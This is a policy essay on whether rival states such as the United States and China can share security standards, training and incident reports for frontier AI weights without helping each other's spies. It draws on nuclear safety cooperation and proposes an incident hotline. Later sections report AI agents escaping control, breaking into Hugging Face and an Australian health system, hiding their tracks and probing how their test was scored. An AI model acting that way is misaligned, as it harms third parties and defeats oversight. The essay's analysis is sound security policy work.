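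Guidance for level 5 seems the most harmful to A's spying, because it tells B how to keep out A's best spies. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likewise lists capable and highly motivated states among the threats to data centres that train frontier models. But B can't apply the guidance quickly, because it has to put up shielded buildings, vet staff, and persuade chipmakers to add features that take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues don't expect laboratories to reach level 5 before 2028, and they doubt that private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. A's services would lose some of their present ways in, but they would have time to look for others.

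Spies could lose more if suppliers adopt the guidance. If American laboratories persuade a chipmaker to encrypt the connections between its chips, every customer who buys the next generation gets the feature, including those American spies would rather leave exposed. Protecting American laboratories this way would have that effect even if Washington had no wish to help China.

Officially recommending a standard is separate from publishing it, and the effect on spying is easier to isolate. Suppose the two governments jointly endorsed a level 3 standard that was already public. Managers often resist security measures because they slow researchers down. A security chief in Shanghai could use the endorsement to persuade managers who had resisted for a year, and American services might then lose access that they would otherwise have kept. The endorsement is meant to improve security in this way,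 though at level 3 a state service could still bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery.

### When a standard starts to describe real defences

A more detailed standard is more useful to the people who follow it, but attackers can also learn more from it about what to prepare for. The effect is clearest when a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights is written at four levels of detail.

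| Level of detail | Example | What a spy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Copying the weights out should take years | Almost nothing |
| Method | Send all outgoing data over links with limited capacity | What careful laboratories probably do |
| Figure | Let out no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size each year | How long a theft over the network would take |
| Completed plan | The make of the limiter at a named site, and the rate that sets off its alarm | What to attack and how to stay unnoticed |

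RAND gives the 5 per cent figure as an example for level 4. Since the limit works even when a thief knows it, a standard can safely go as far as the third row. The fourth row describes a real defence, which only the laboratory and people it trusts need to see.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, on which the level 5 draft builds, already makes this division. Many of its controls contain blanks. One, for example, requires two people to authorise certain actions but leaves each organisation to decide which actions. Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of the blanks for everybody and leave others open. Two rivals could share the controls and keep secret how each filled in the remaining blanks, which would meet the condition that Bucknall and colleagues set fairly exactly.

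The division is less clear when only a few laboratories use the standard. A spy learns little about any one company from a rule that thousands might be following, but if only three or four American laboratories ever reach level 5, every blank that the draft fills in describes nearly all of them. Public promises make this worse. AI companies have published policies that tie the strength of their security to the abilities of their models, and a company might want to announce that it has reached a given level. If it said that it followed RAND's level 3 list exactly, a foreign recruiter would know that no more than 20 of its employees could copy the weights, and could start trying to identify them.

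A standard can also identify weaknesses in products that laboratories already use. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs don't try to stop physical attacks. Disclosing this did little harm because Nvidia had itself published papers on these protections. But a flaw that only an intelligence service or a laboratory's own testers had found would not belong in a shared standard until the maker had repaired it.

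Personnel rules are probably the first area where a joint text would have to leave out detail. The level 5 draft refers readers to a separate framework for the techniques used to monitor staff and the thresholds that trigger action. If several laboratories adopted the same thresholds, a disloyal employee who learned them at one would know how to avoid attention at the others. Rivals could agree that a laboratory should watch the people who handle its weights, but each laboratory would do better to choose its own warning signs and keep them secret.

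## Technical advice and training

A standard can require a laboratory to monitor the people who handle its weights, but it can't teach a manager to tell a disloyal employee from an unhappy one. People mostly learn that by working through cases with experienced colleagues and getting some of them wrong. Specialists from state A can teach such skills to specialists from state B without accessing B's systems, but unlike publication, this requires them to meet.

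How much the two sides have to meet depends on what B lacks. If nobody in B's laboratory has thought of requiring two people to approve any copying, A can explain the idea in a sentence. If B's staff know they should look for intruders but rarely find any, they lack a skill, and much of a skill is tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Although written descriptions of the design were public, the only teams that succeeded had been in contact with somebody who already had a working laser.

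### A lock that was easy to describe

A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon's arming circuit incomplete until somebody enters the right code. The crew guarding the weapon doesn't hold the code, so a mutinous officer or a thief can't set it off, at least not quickly. American engineers developed the first links around 1960, when many American weapons were kept on allied bases in Europe with very few American guards. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered links for the weapons there.

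Washington wanted Moscow to have similar locks, because a Soviet officer acting alone could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a speech at a public symposium, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them. Soviet engineers could learn what the device was for and roughly how it worked. The Americans kept their codes and warhead designs secret and didn't need to send anyone to fit a lock to a Soviet weapon.

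They could be this open because the early links were little more than combination locks joined to an electric switch. A competent engineer could build one from a short description and adapt it to weapons that no American had seen. The description didn't help a thief much without the code.

Someone with tools and enough time could bypass early links. American engineers later put the links deep inside the warhead, where a thief could hardly reach them without wrecking the weapon, and designed them to disable it after several wrong codes. A link like this is much harder to explain to a rival, because the engineer has to say where it sits and which parts depend on it, and that reveals something about the warhead. The rival's engineers would also have to describe their own warheads to get useful advice, because the designs differ.

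### Ding's theory and his four cases

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, asked why the United States has shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and not with others. An accidental explosion anywhere endangers everybody, so an experienced nuclear state ought to want all the others to have this technology. Earlier explanations of why it doesn't always share it focused on leaders' reluctance to let voters see them helping an enemy, and their fear that the help would spread nuclear weapons or improve them. Ding thinks the technology itself also matters.

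One state can share a simple device with another by sending information about it. A complex device has many parts that depend on each other, so a written description leaves out much of what an engineer needs to know, and people from both sides have to work together to pass on the rest. While they do, the helpers may reveal things they are supposed to protect. They will take that risk only if they trust the other side's engineers and have learnt what not to disclose, and Ding thinks this trust grows out of earlier technical cooperation. If he is right, rivals can share simple technology even when relations are very bad, but they can share complex technology only after their specialists have worked together for some time.

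Ding tests the theory on four cases, using archives and interviews.

| Recipient | Years | Technology | Earlier work between specialists | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Shared it |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Too little to build trust | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared it |

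American and Russian weapons scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories since 1992, alongside the larger American effort to help guard Russian nuclear sites. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes a later project in which a Russian institute built a system for tracking warheads in storage and on the move. The institute used only Russian technology and built a mock-up of the storage and transport operations to test the system. Specialists from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, then helped evaluate the design and the results. This way, the Americans could share their judgement of what makes a good system without Russia having to accept American equipment.

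Political risk alone can't explain these outcomes. Washington told Moscow about the locks in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, but refused to help China in a decade when the two countries traded heavily and their presidents visited each other. The Soviet Union got its help through a speech, which didn't require senators to vote for funding, so that help may have been possible partly because few people noticed it.

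Proliferation risk explains the Pakistani case rather well. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 but counts as a non-nuclear state under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the recognised nuclear states to help others make such weapons. According to a 2007 *New York Times* report, the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, including on helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, but had not shared the weapon locks known as permissive action links. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. The United States gave simple help but not complex help, as Ding would expect, but the law, Pakistani suspicion and the American worry that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons more ready for use could each have produced the same result.

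China is a better test, because the legal obstacle was weaker. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives the background in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, who had run the same laboratory in the 1970s and was by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. The Chinese asked him for help with permissive action links. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying the treaty did not allow it. That reason was doubtful, because the treaty counts China, which first tested a weapon in 1964, as a nuclear state. The basic idea of the lock had been public for almost twenty years, so China presumably wanted something more detailed, which fits Ding's theory.

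Hecker's account of the 1990s fits Ding's argument less well. By 1994 the weapons scientists had a good relationship, and the Chinese said they were particularly interested in making weapons safer. Officials in Washington then limited the cooperation to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, because many of them worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. In Hecker's account, the scientists were building the trust that Ding describes until the US government stopped them. Ding could answer that scientists never build enough trust without permission to work together, but then the lack of trust would be an effect of the political decision.

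China and Russia also differed in how much they stood to learn. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Hecker says the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, while China would clearly have had more to gain. An American official could reasonably have feared that advice on safer warheads would also teach China to make better ones. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of that fear from the effect of a lack of trust.

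### What American and Chinese laboratories shared

The two countries went much further in protecting civilian nuclear material. From 1984 the US Energy Department supported visits and courses that taught Chinese specialists to measure and account for nuclear material and notice when some is missing. Five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories by July 1994. According to Hecker, these people laid the foundation of China's system for controlling nuclear material and applied it first at the country's two nuclear power plants. Yanliang Pan writes in a history of the cooperation for the *Foreign Service Journal* that by the late 1980s Chinese safety and security specialists were spending months or years at American laboratories and at the US nuclear regulator. Many took senior posts at home and brought American practices with them.

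The results took a long time to appear. In 1994, ten years after the training started, Hecker first toured the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the main civilian partner, and found safety and security "lax or non-existent". He says this has changed dramatically over some 40 visits since. The Americans can't claim all the credit, because China was also taking part in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and rebuilding its nuclear industry. Hecker also spent years arguing for the exchanges, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

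The weapons laboratories started their own programme in the mid-1990s. Six American agencies and departments supervised it, and it produced workshops, joint projects and, in June 1998, a week-long demonstration in Beijing of how alarms, measurements and record-keeping can work as one system. The programme ended within a year of the demonstration because of espionage accusations that had arisen outside it. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the Central Intelligence Agency evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. A committee of Congress under Christopher Cox, set up in 1998 to investigate technology that American satellite companies had passed to China, concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors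 never charged him with spying, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of Central Intelligence. It found that China had obtained secret information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its programme, though more likely by informing Chinese designs than by letting China copy American ones. The panel also thought contacts between laboratories might be valuable for safety, and asked for a separate assessment of them. Hecker says that Congress ignored this advice and that nobody has since proved the accusation of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. The exchanges ended, although nobody has shown that China used them to steal secrets.

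Efforts to restart the cooperation failed over the wording of a letter. China had broken off contact with the American laboratories, and General Qian Shaojun, who ran its weapons research, wanted Washington to state in writing that the cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible, could get colleagues in the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not that the United States had benefited. Qian would not give way, partly for personal reasons. Chinese newspapers had repeated the Cox committee's claims, and the public came to believe China's celebrated bomb-makers had copied their work from America. Hecker heard that even the scientists' friends and relatives believed it.

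The civilian side recovered, perhaps because it had less to do with anybody's secrets. American and Chinese specialists held another demonstration in Beijing in 2005 and worked together to secure radioactive sources before the 2008 Olympics. The weapons scientists mostly stayed away. Hecker says he isn't sure how much of the improvement spread to the Chinese weapons complex, although elsewhere he says he believes cooperation made all of China's nuclear sites much safer. Meanwhile, the Chinese weapons laboratories worked with Russian ones, mainly on weapons-related science rather than on guarding weapons. By refusing to work with the Chinese laboratories, Washington kept American knowledge from them but gave up most of its influence over what they learnt.

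Hecker later continued this work outside government, at Stanford University. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops that Stanford held in Beijing with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020, on subjects that included security against nuclear terrorism. Advice on guarding against criminals is of little use to people who don't expect to face them. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues told him it was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits to change their minds.

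### A training centre in Beijing

The largest product of the civilian cooperation is the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, about 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square. China was one of several countries that promised to build such a centre at the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, and it signed an agreement with the United States in January 2011. The centre opened on 18 March 2016. *Nuclear training center on display* (Dong, 2016) reports that China paid 65 per cent of the cost and the United States 35 per cent. Ernest Moniz, then the US energy secretary, said five American laboratories were involved.

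The centre teaches testing security equipment, detecting intruders, training armed response teams and stopping smugglers, according to Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. It has room for about 2,000 trainees a year from China and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). Pregenzer wrote during the design stage that the equipment test areas would largely follow those at Sandia, so trainees could set up a sensor, try to get past it and see why it failed. Giaquinto, Hexel and colleagues (2017), in *U.S. – China Collaboration to Standup Destructive Analysis Laboratories*, report that America's Oak Ridge laboratory and the Chinese operator jointly set up laboratories for analysing samples of nuclear material, and courses in how to do it.

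The centre's Chinese operator, the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, hired its own staff to write and teach the courses, according to Miriam D'Onofrio of the US National Nuclear Security Administration and her colleagues. The Americans therefore needed to train mainly these instructors, who could then teach thousands of others without an American present. This reduced the number of people whom either side's spies could meet. It also meant that the centre could survive when the two governments quarrelled soon afterwards.

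The cooperation never formally covered military sites, which matter most. The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* observed in 2016 that the two countries had made great progress in every area except the military. Pregenzer had suggested five years earlier that they could extend the cooperation to military sites, since the same principles apply to guarding a weapons store and a power station. Chinese instructors were free to teach military guards themselves, but American specialists would not necessarily have known whether they did.

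In 2018 the US government severely restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing the theft of technology and the risk of military use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says strategic competition has since "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security, and Thorpe says official channels are down. Private experts still meet, and on 28 and 29 July 2026 NTI held a dialogue at the centre with its Chinese operator and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, the latest of several since 2018. The participants discussed small reactors, international rules and the use of AI to detect intruders and keep track of nuclear material. They agreed that people must stay involved in decisions that use AI at nuclear sites, and that AI-driven cyberattacks could damage critical systems there.

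The dialogue keeps people in touch, which may make later technical work easier if Ding is right. It doesn't replace the training, because experts who present papers to each other for two days mostly exchange opinions. The organisers are also the main source on how well it went.

### How training leaks

A state that gives technical advice can learn from the other side's questions. In 1994 Hecker's team at Los Alamos concluded from talks with Chinese weapons scientists that Chinese warheads were apparently not designed to prevent a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive went off by accident at a single point. Ten years later Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, told Hecker that guarding nuclear materials was not his organisation's main interest, because only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on that and related matters. American intelligence officers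 would have wanted both facts, and the Chinese revealed them while discussing what help they needed.

Visitors can also look for information. Five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites in 1990. Three of them analysed foreign intelligence, and Hecker says the Chinese knew this. Pan reports that what American visitors learnt about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more accurately. The hosts presumably thought the contact was worthwhile, and they could still hide what mattered most to them. In October 1994, while Hecker was visiting their laboratory in Sichuan, its scientists carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without his knowledge.

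Instructors give away information too, because good teachers use examples and the easiest ones come from their own work. A guard commander asked how an intruder might get past a fence is likely to think of the fence at their own site. Equipment can also reveal information. A test field modeled on Sandia's shows Chinese engineers which kinds of sensor Sandia considers worth testing.

Trainees also learn how the other side organises its work. Hecker thinks China was always more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets, which go out of date. He believes its weapons establishment later rebuilt itself partly on the American model, as a set of research laboratories with its own graduate school. He offers this as evidence that China did not simply steal its way to success. Opponents of exchanges could use the same evidence to argue that a rival can gain a great deal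 from visits that break no rules.

Finally, training brings together people whom spies would like to recruit. A list of participants shows a foreign intelligence service who guards what, and a stay of several months gives it time to find out who is in debt or feels badly treated. Legal cooperation doesn't remove the motive to spy. According to the US Justice Department, Chinese hackers broke into the reactor company Westinghouse while it was negotiating a legal transfer of technology to China.

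Training on invented facilities reduces how much questions and examples reveal about real ones. Sandia, which has taught an international course on protecting nuclear sites since 1978, has written detailed descriptions of imaginary sites for exercises, such as the Shapash Nuclear Research Institute. Trainees study the site's buildings and guards, look for a way in, and propose improvements. A trainee who is worried about the back gate at home can ask about the back gate at Shapash, and an instructor can criticise the guards there without describing any real ones. The questions still reveal something, but the other side can't be sure whether they come from the exercise or from concerns about a real site.

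If the two sides publish the syllabus and course materials in advance, their intelligence services can object before the course starts, and instructors know what they may discuss. Politicians at home can also see what the rival is getting, which might have made the exchanges of the 1990s easier to defend. But the most useful teaching is often unscripted, such as an instructor's answer to an unexpected question, so a script that prevented all leaks would also prevent students from learning much of the skill.

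Neither measure does much to prevent recruitment by spies. The two governments could send retired specialists or professional teachers instead of people who currently guard secrets, and hold courses at a site that contains no secrets. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), for example, has a training facility that foreigners can enter easily, where they practise on real uranium and plutonium.

### Teaching people to guard model weights

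For some protections of model weights, as with the early permissive action link, the idea is most of what a laboratory needs. An instructor can teach from a syllabus how to inventory every copy of the weights, reduce the number of people who can reach them, store encryption keys separately, require two people to approve copying, and calculate how slowly data must leave a server for a theft to take years. Competent engineers can apply these measures without describing their own systems, and RAND's report already explains many of them. A course mainly adds the chance to ask questions, and perhaps a certificate that helps a security chief persuade management.

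Other skills take practice, which trainees can get in a fictional laboratory. They can search a week of computer logs for an employee who copies a little of the model every night, try to smuggle data past a limit on outgoing traffic, or interview an actor playing a researcher with gambling debts. Cyber defenders already train this way in Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, where national teams defend an imaginary country's networks against live attacks.

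People learning to protect AI weights can practice on published ones, whereas people learning to measure plutonium eventually need some plutonium, which is why Los Alamos keeps material for its courses. A large model that DeepSeek has published takes up the same disk space and network capacity as an unpublished model of the same size, and a thief who copies it leaves similar traces. The invented laboratory could therefore be quite realistic and contain nothing worth stealing.

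A practice system would still be much smaller and tidier than a real one, which matters for skills that depend on the particular system. The right limit for an alarm on unusual copying depends on what the laboratory's researchers do on an ordinary day. Defenders also have to find forgotten routes to the weights, such as an old backup or a contractor's account that nobody closed. Removing an intruder is harder still, because they have to find every way in that he has prepared before he notices and uses another. People get good at these things by working on live systems, and a foreign adviser who joined in would see what a spy wants to see.

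Training can reduce the need for such an adviser but not remove it. A's instructors can use made-up records to teach B's staff a method for setting the limit, and the staff can then apply it to their own records without telling anyone the result. The instructors can also give B's staff a procedure for finding forgotten accounts and practise it with them on the invented network. B's staff will do the work less well than an experienced outsider would, at least for the first few years, but B may prefer that to showing a rival its network.

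Training in detecting intruders is the kind A's intelligence service should worry about most. Teaching nuclear guards to watch a fence better makes one kind of site safer, but someone who learns to find hackers in an AI laboratory can also find them in a ministry or a military network, and may move there for a better job or because the state requires it. If A teaches B's staff which traces to look for, it also tells B's spies which traces not to leave in A's networks. A course for the security staff of private laboratories could cover only criminals' methods, which security companies already describe publicly, and leave out anything A learnt from watching states. The trainees would still become better at noticing A's less careful operations.

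Ding's theory gives rivals a reason to start with elementary subjects and not to wait too long. The two-person rule and the limit on outgoing data are separate from the model they protect, much as the first locks were separate from the warhead. The strongest protections now under development would keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside special chips, so they depend on how the chips work and how the laboratory runs its models. An American engineer would have to discuss American chips and software to explain such a system fully, and would have to learn about Chinese ones to adapt it for a Chinese laboratory. If rivals ever want to share such protections, their security staff will need to have worked together on simpler things first.

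## Sharing incident lessons and warnings

Real break-ins reveal mistakes that nobody would think to invent for a training exercise, so rivals could help each other by sharing what went wrong in their own laboratories. "Incident sharing" can refer to several kinds of message, and some disadvantage the sender much more than others.

### Warnings, indicators and lessons

An urgent warning concerns a danger that exists now or may start within hours, so it is worthless a week later. For example, state A might tell state B that AI agents belonging to one of A's companies have escaped control and are attacking computers in B. The warning needs only a few facts, such as what is happening, that nobody ordered the attack, and whom to call.

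A technical indicator is a trace that helps defenders recognise a particular attacker, such as a network address or the digital fingerprint of a file the attacker leaves behind. B's engineers can search their records for indicators, which stay useful only until the attacker learns that defenders have them. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators for a hacking unit it linked to the Chinese army, and it later reported that the unit had changed much of the equipment on the list. An indicator also shows B's spies what A can see.

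A lesson explains why a break-in succeeded and what would have prevented it. It can be shared months later, often without names. Any laboratory can learn from hearing that a former contractor's account stayed open for a year.

### What each part of a report reveals

Suppose a thief gets into a laboratory in A and copies part of a model's weights. The security team writes a report, and A's government considers sending it to B. B's laboratories and spies would both read it, for different reasons.

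| Part of the report | What B's laboratories can use | What B's spies learn |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | What thieves are after | Where A kept the weights, and who may now have a copy |
| How the thief got in | The mistake to look for at home | A way into other organisations with the same weakness |
| When staff noticed | How long a thief can go unseen | How long they might stay unseen themselves |
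| How staff noticed | Which alarms work | Which alarms to avoid |
| What staff changed | Which repairs to make | Which ways in have closed, and which may still be open |

Defenders benefit most from learning how the thief got in, but how much A risks by telling them depends on the cause. If an employee approved a copying request without reading it, A can say so freely. If the thief used a flaw in a program that other American companies also run, A has to wait until those companies have fixed it.

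The most useful part of an incident report for spies is usually the account of how staff noticed the break-in, since a known alarm is easier to avoid. The time between the break-in and its discovery also helps them judge whether they would have days or months for an operation. A can leave out most of this without losing the lesson. For example, it can say that monitoring outgoing data worked, which may persuade a reluctant manager in B to pay for such monitoring, without saying how much data set off the alarm.

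B's spies can also learn from what the list of repairs leaves out. If the laboratory has replaced its login system and changed every password, but the report doesn't mention its backups, the backups are a sensible place to attack next.

### When the intruder was the recipient's own service

The report does far more harm if the thief worked for B. A spy whose access stops can't tell whether somebody noticed him or an engineer happened to replace the server. From the report, his service learns that A caught him, when, and perhaps how. The service can then stop trusting whatever it collected after the date he was caught, since A may have fed it false files. It can also change its methods in other operations that used the same tools. If A was secretly watching some of those operations, perhaps in its own ministries, A loses sight of them.

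An incomplete report can be almost as revealing. If B's spies got into three servers and the report mentions only one, they will guess that the other two are still safe to use.

Rivals would do better to let each side withhold any incident report without giving a reason, even though this weakens the arrangement and a government could use it to hide embarrassing incidents. If state A had to report every break-in, no single report would reveal much, but state B's spies could infer from A's silence that it hadn't noticed them. They could also break into a minor system on purpose to see whether a report arrived.

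A will often not know who the thief was. In September 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against members of APT41, a Chinese hacking group, over attacks on more than 100 companies. The group's targets interested the Chinese state, but its members also stole video-game currency and extorted money, and one had boasted of connections to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. If A warns B about criminals, its report could reach people who employ them.

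Governments sometimes publish details of an intrusion despite these drawbacks. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and outside experts, published a long account in April 2024. It included the date the State Department noticed the hackers, and disclosed that an alert written by the department's own staff had detected them and that Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained a crucial key. Microsoft had announced the intrusion nine months earlier, so the hackers already knew their operation had failed, and the panel wanted public pressure on Microsoft to improve. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, and published dates and a count of the tools used.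 Both governments had an audience at home in mind, and might not have sent the same facts privately to help the other.

### When the thieves were criminals

If a criminal gang stole the weights, B's spies still learn something about A's alarms but nothing about their own operations. B may also be able to help. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that extorted money from companies by locking their computers, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. The two governments had been discussing such gangs since a summit the previous June, while continuing to spy on each other. The cooperation ended within weeks, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

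Warning a rival about stolen weights, unlike warning it about extortion, could give it the model. If A tells B that a gang on B's territory has a copy of an American model, B's police may seize the gang's computers, and A could never be sure that B had deleted the model. A might still prefer this to leaving the weights with the gang, especially if the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. But B's spies could also get the copy from the gang, which would be easier than breaking into the laboratory. A therefore has good reason to share the cause of a theft quickly but to be much more cautious about sharing the copy's location.

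### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for urgent warnings, alongside a wider dialogue on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* (Tom's Hardware) describes two kinds of alert under discussion before the summit. One side might warn the other of a rogue AI system it had detected anywhere in the world, or explain that its own autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack.

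The main worry is misunderstanding. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving the affected government only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents should trigger an alert, and the experts VOA interviewed gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an alert when an AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished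 accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

None of these triggers clearly covers the theft of model weights. Under Chan's trigger, a theft would count only after somebody had used the model to do serious harm. Similarly, a Californian law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to report unauthorised access to model weights only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A government that wants time to prepare for a stolen model needs to hear of the theft before it causes harm.

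It also isn't clear what kinds of notification the two sides would send (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November neither had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Kratsios has set a limit for the American side, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

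Triolo points out that a government can't pass on what its companies don't tell it, so both countries would first need rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They could then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and have technical staff run the channel. China is further along with such rules. Its AI rules include incident reporting, as Elmgren noted for RAND, and since November 2025 it has also required companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours.

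Nuclear accidents offer a model for the reporting threshold. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states quickly negotiated a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and matter for safety there. The convention lists the facts to send, such as the time, place and likely cause. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The United States, the Soviet Union and China could all sign because the duty depended on effects abroad and didn't require them to open their weapons programmes. An AI channel could likewise start with AI systems in one country that are causing damage in the other.

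Warning each other quickly will be harder. The Hugging Face break-in took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, American officials could not have explained the attack for about a week. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health system in June. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) reports that the company didn't discover this until August and told the Australian government in September.

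The victim may therefore have to call first and ask whether the attack came from the other side's AI. By asking, the victim reveals that it has noticed an intruder. If the intruder is a spy, the official who answers has to lie or refuse to answer, and if officials always answer "no" when that is true, refusing reveals the spying. One solution is to staff the channel with people who know nothing about intelligence operations and can speak only for AI companies. They could say that no American developer has reported losing control of an agent, which would be true whether or not the intruder was a spy.

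The caller also has to believe the answer. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, told Channel 4 News that each side needs a way to convince the other that an agent acted by itself. The agent's instructions and the record of what it did would be good evidence, but they would also reveal how the company builds and monitors its agents. A could offer something less revealing, such as the network addresses its agents are using, so that B can block them and see whether the attack stops. Those addresses belong to A's own company, so sharing them exposes no spy. A government could still launch an attack and blame an agent. That explanation would be more believable if the warning arrived before the victim noticed anything, because a government that wanted the attack to succeed would not send one.

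Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. If B used a warning to find a weak American laboratory, or published it to embarrass Washington, A would have good reason to stop sending them. Earlier channels have mostly failed for simpler reasons. The United States and China set up a hotline on cybercrime under their 2015 agreement, and the talks it served lapsed after 2017. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and regular exchanges about minor incidents would be one way to form it.

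### What AI companies made public in 2026

AI companies have already published some facts about incidents, so rivals have examples of what can safely be shared with everyone. On 26 August OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released their own. The reports gave the dates, the number of agents, their attempts to hide their tracks and how long OpenAI took to recognise them as its own. METR also reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test they were taking would be scored.

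The public at first learnt less about the Australian case. They were told the month of the intrusion, the kind of system affected, when OpenAI noticed, and that the agents had nearly reached private medical records, but the first announcement did not include a full account of what the agents had done.

OpenAI thus disclosed how long it had taken to notice, which is among the facts a spy would most like to have. But the two months it overlooked its own agents give a foreign service only weak evidence that an intruder could go unnoticed for as long, since OpenAI may watch its weights much more closely than its agents and had presumably changed its monitoring by the time it published.

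The companies were also describing harm that their own systems had done to others, and the victims already knew or had a right to know. A company is under less pressure to disclose a theft of its own information. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of discussions about its technology. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that the company had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. A state that relied on voluntary publication would have had no lesson from this breach to share with other states.

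In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to try to break into about thirty organisations. It published the month it noticed the attacks, the kinds of organisation attacked, and why it thought the case important. It left out the victims' names and the technical indicators. This protected the victims and probably some of Anthropic's methods, but outside security researchers complained that they could not check the claim or search for the same attackers. A rival government would be at least as sceptical of such a report.

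### Making a report safer to send

The simplest protection is delay. A laboratory can wait to share a report until it has repaired the fault and replaced the alarms the report describes. By then, a spy would learn mostly outdated information from it. However, other laboratories may have the same fault and would go unwarned in the meantime. If the cause involves no unrepaired flaw, the laboratory can send a short note on it at once and the rest of the report a year later.

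Removing details from an incident report makes it harder for readers who weren't involved to identify the victim. The report can describe an open contractor account without saying whose it was, or give the season instead of the date. But only a few American companies hold unpublished frontier weights, so a reader told that the victim is "a large developer" has only three or four candidates to consider. The intruder will recognise his own operation from almost any accurate detail, even with the names removed.

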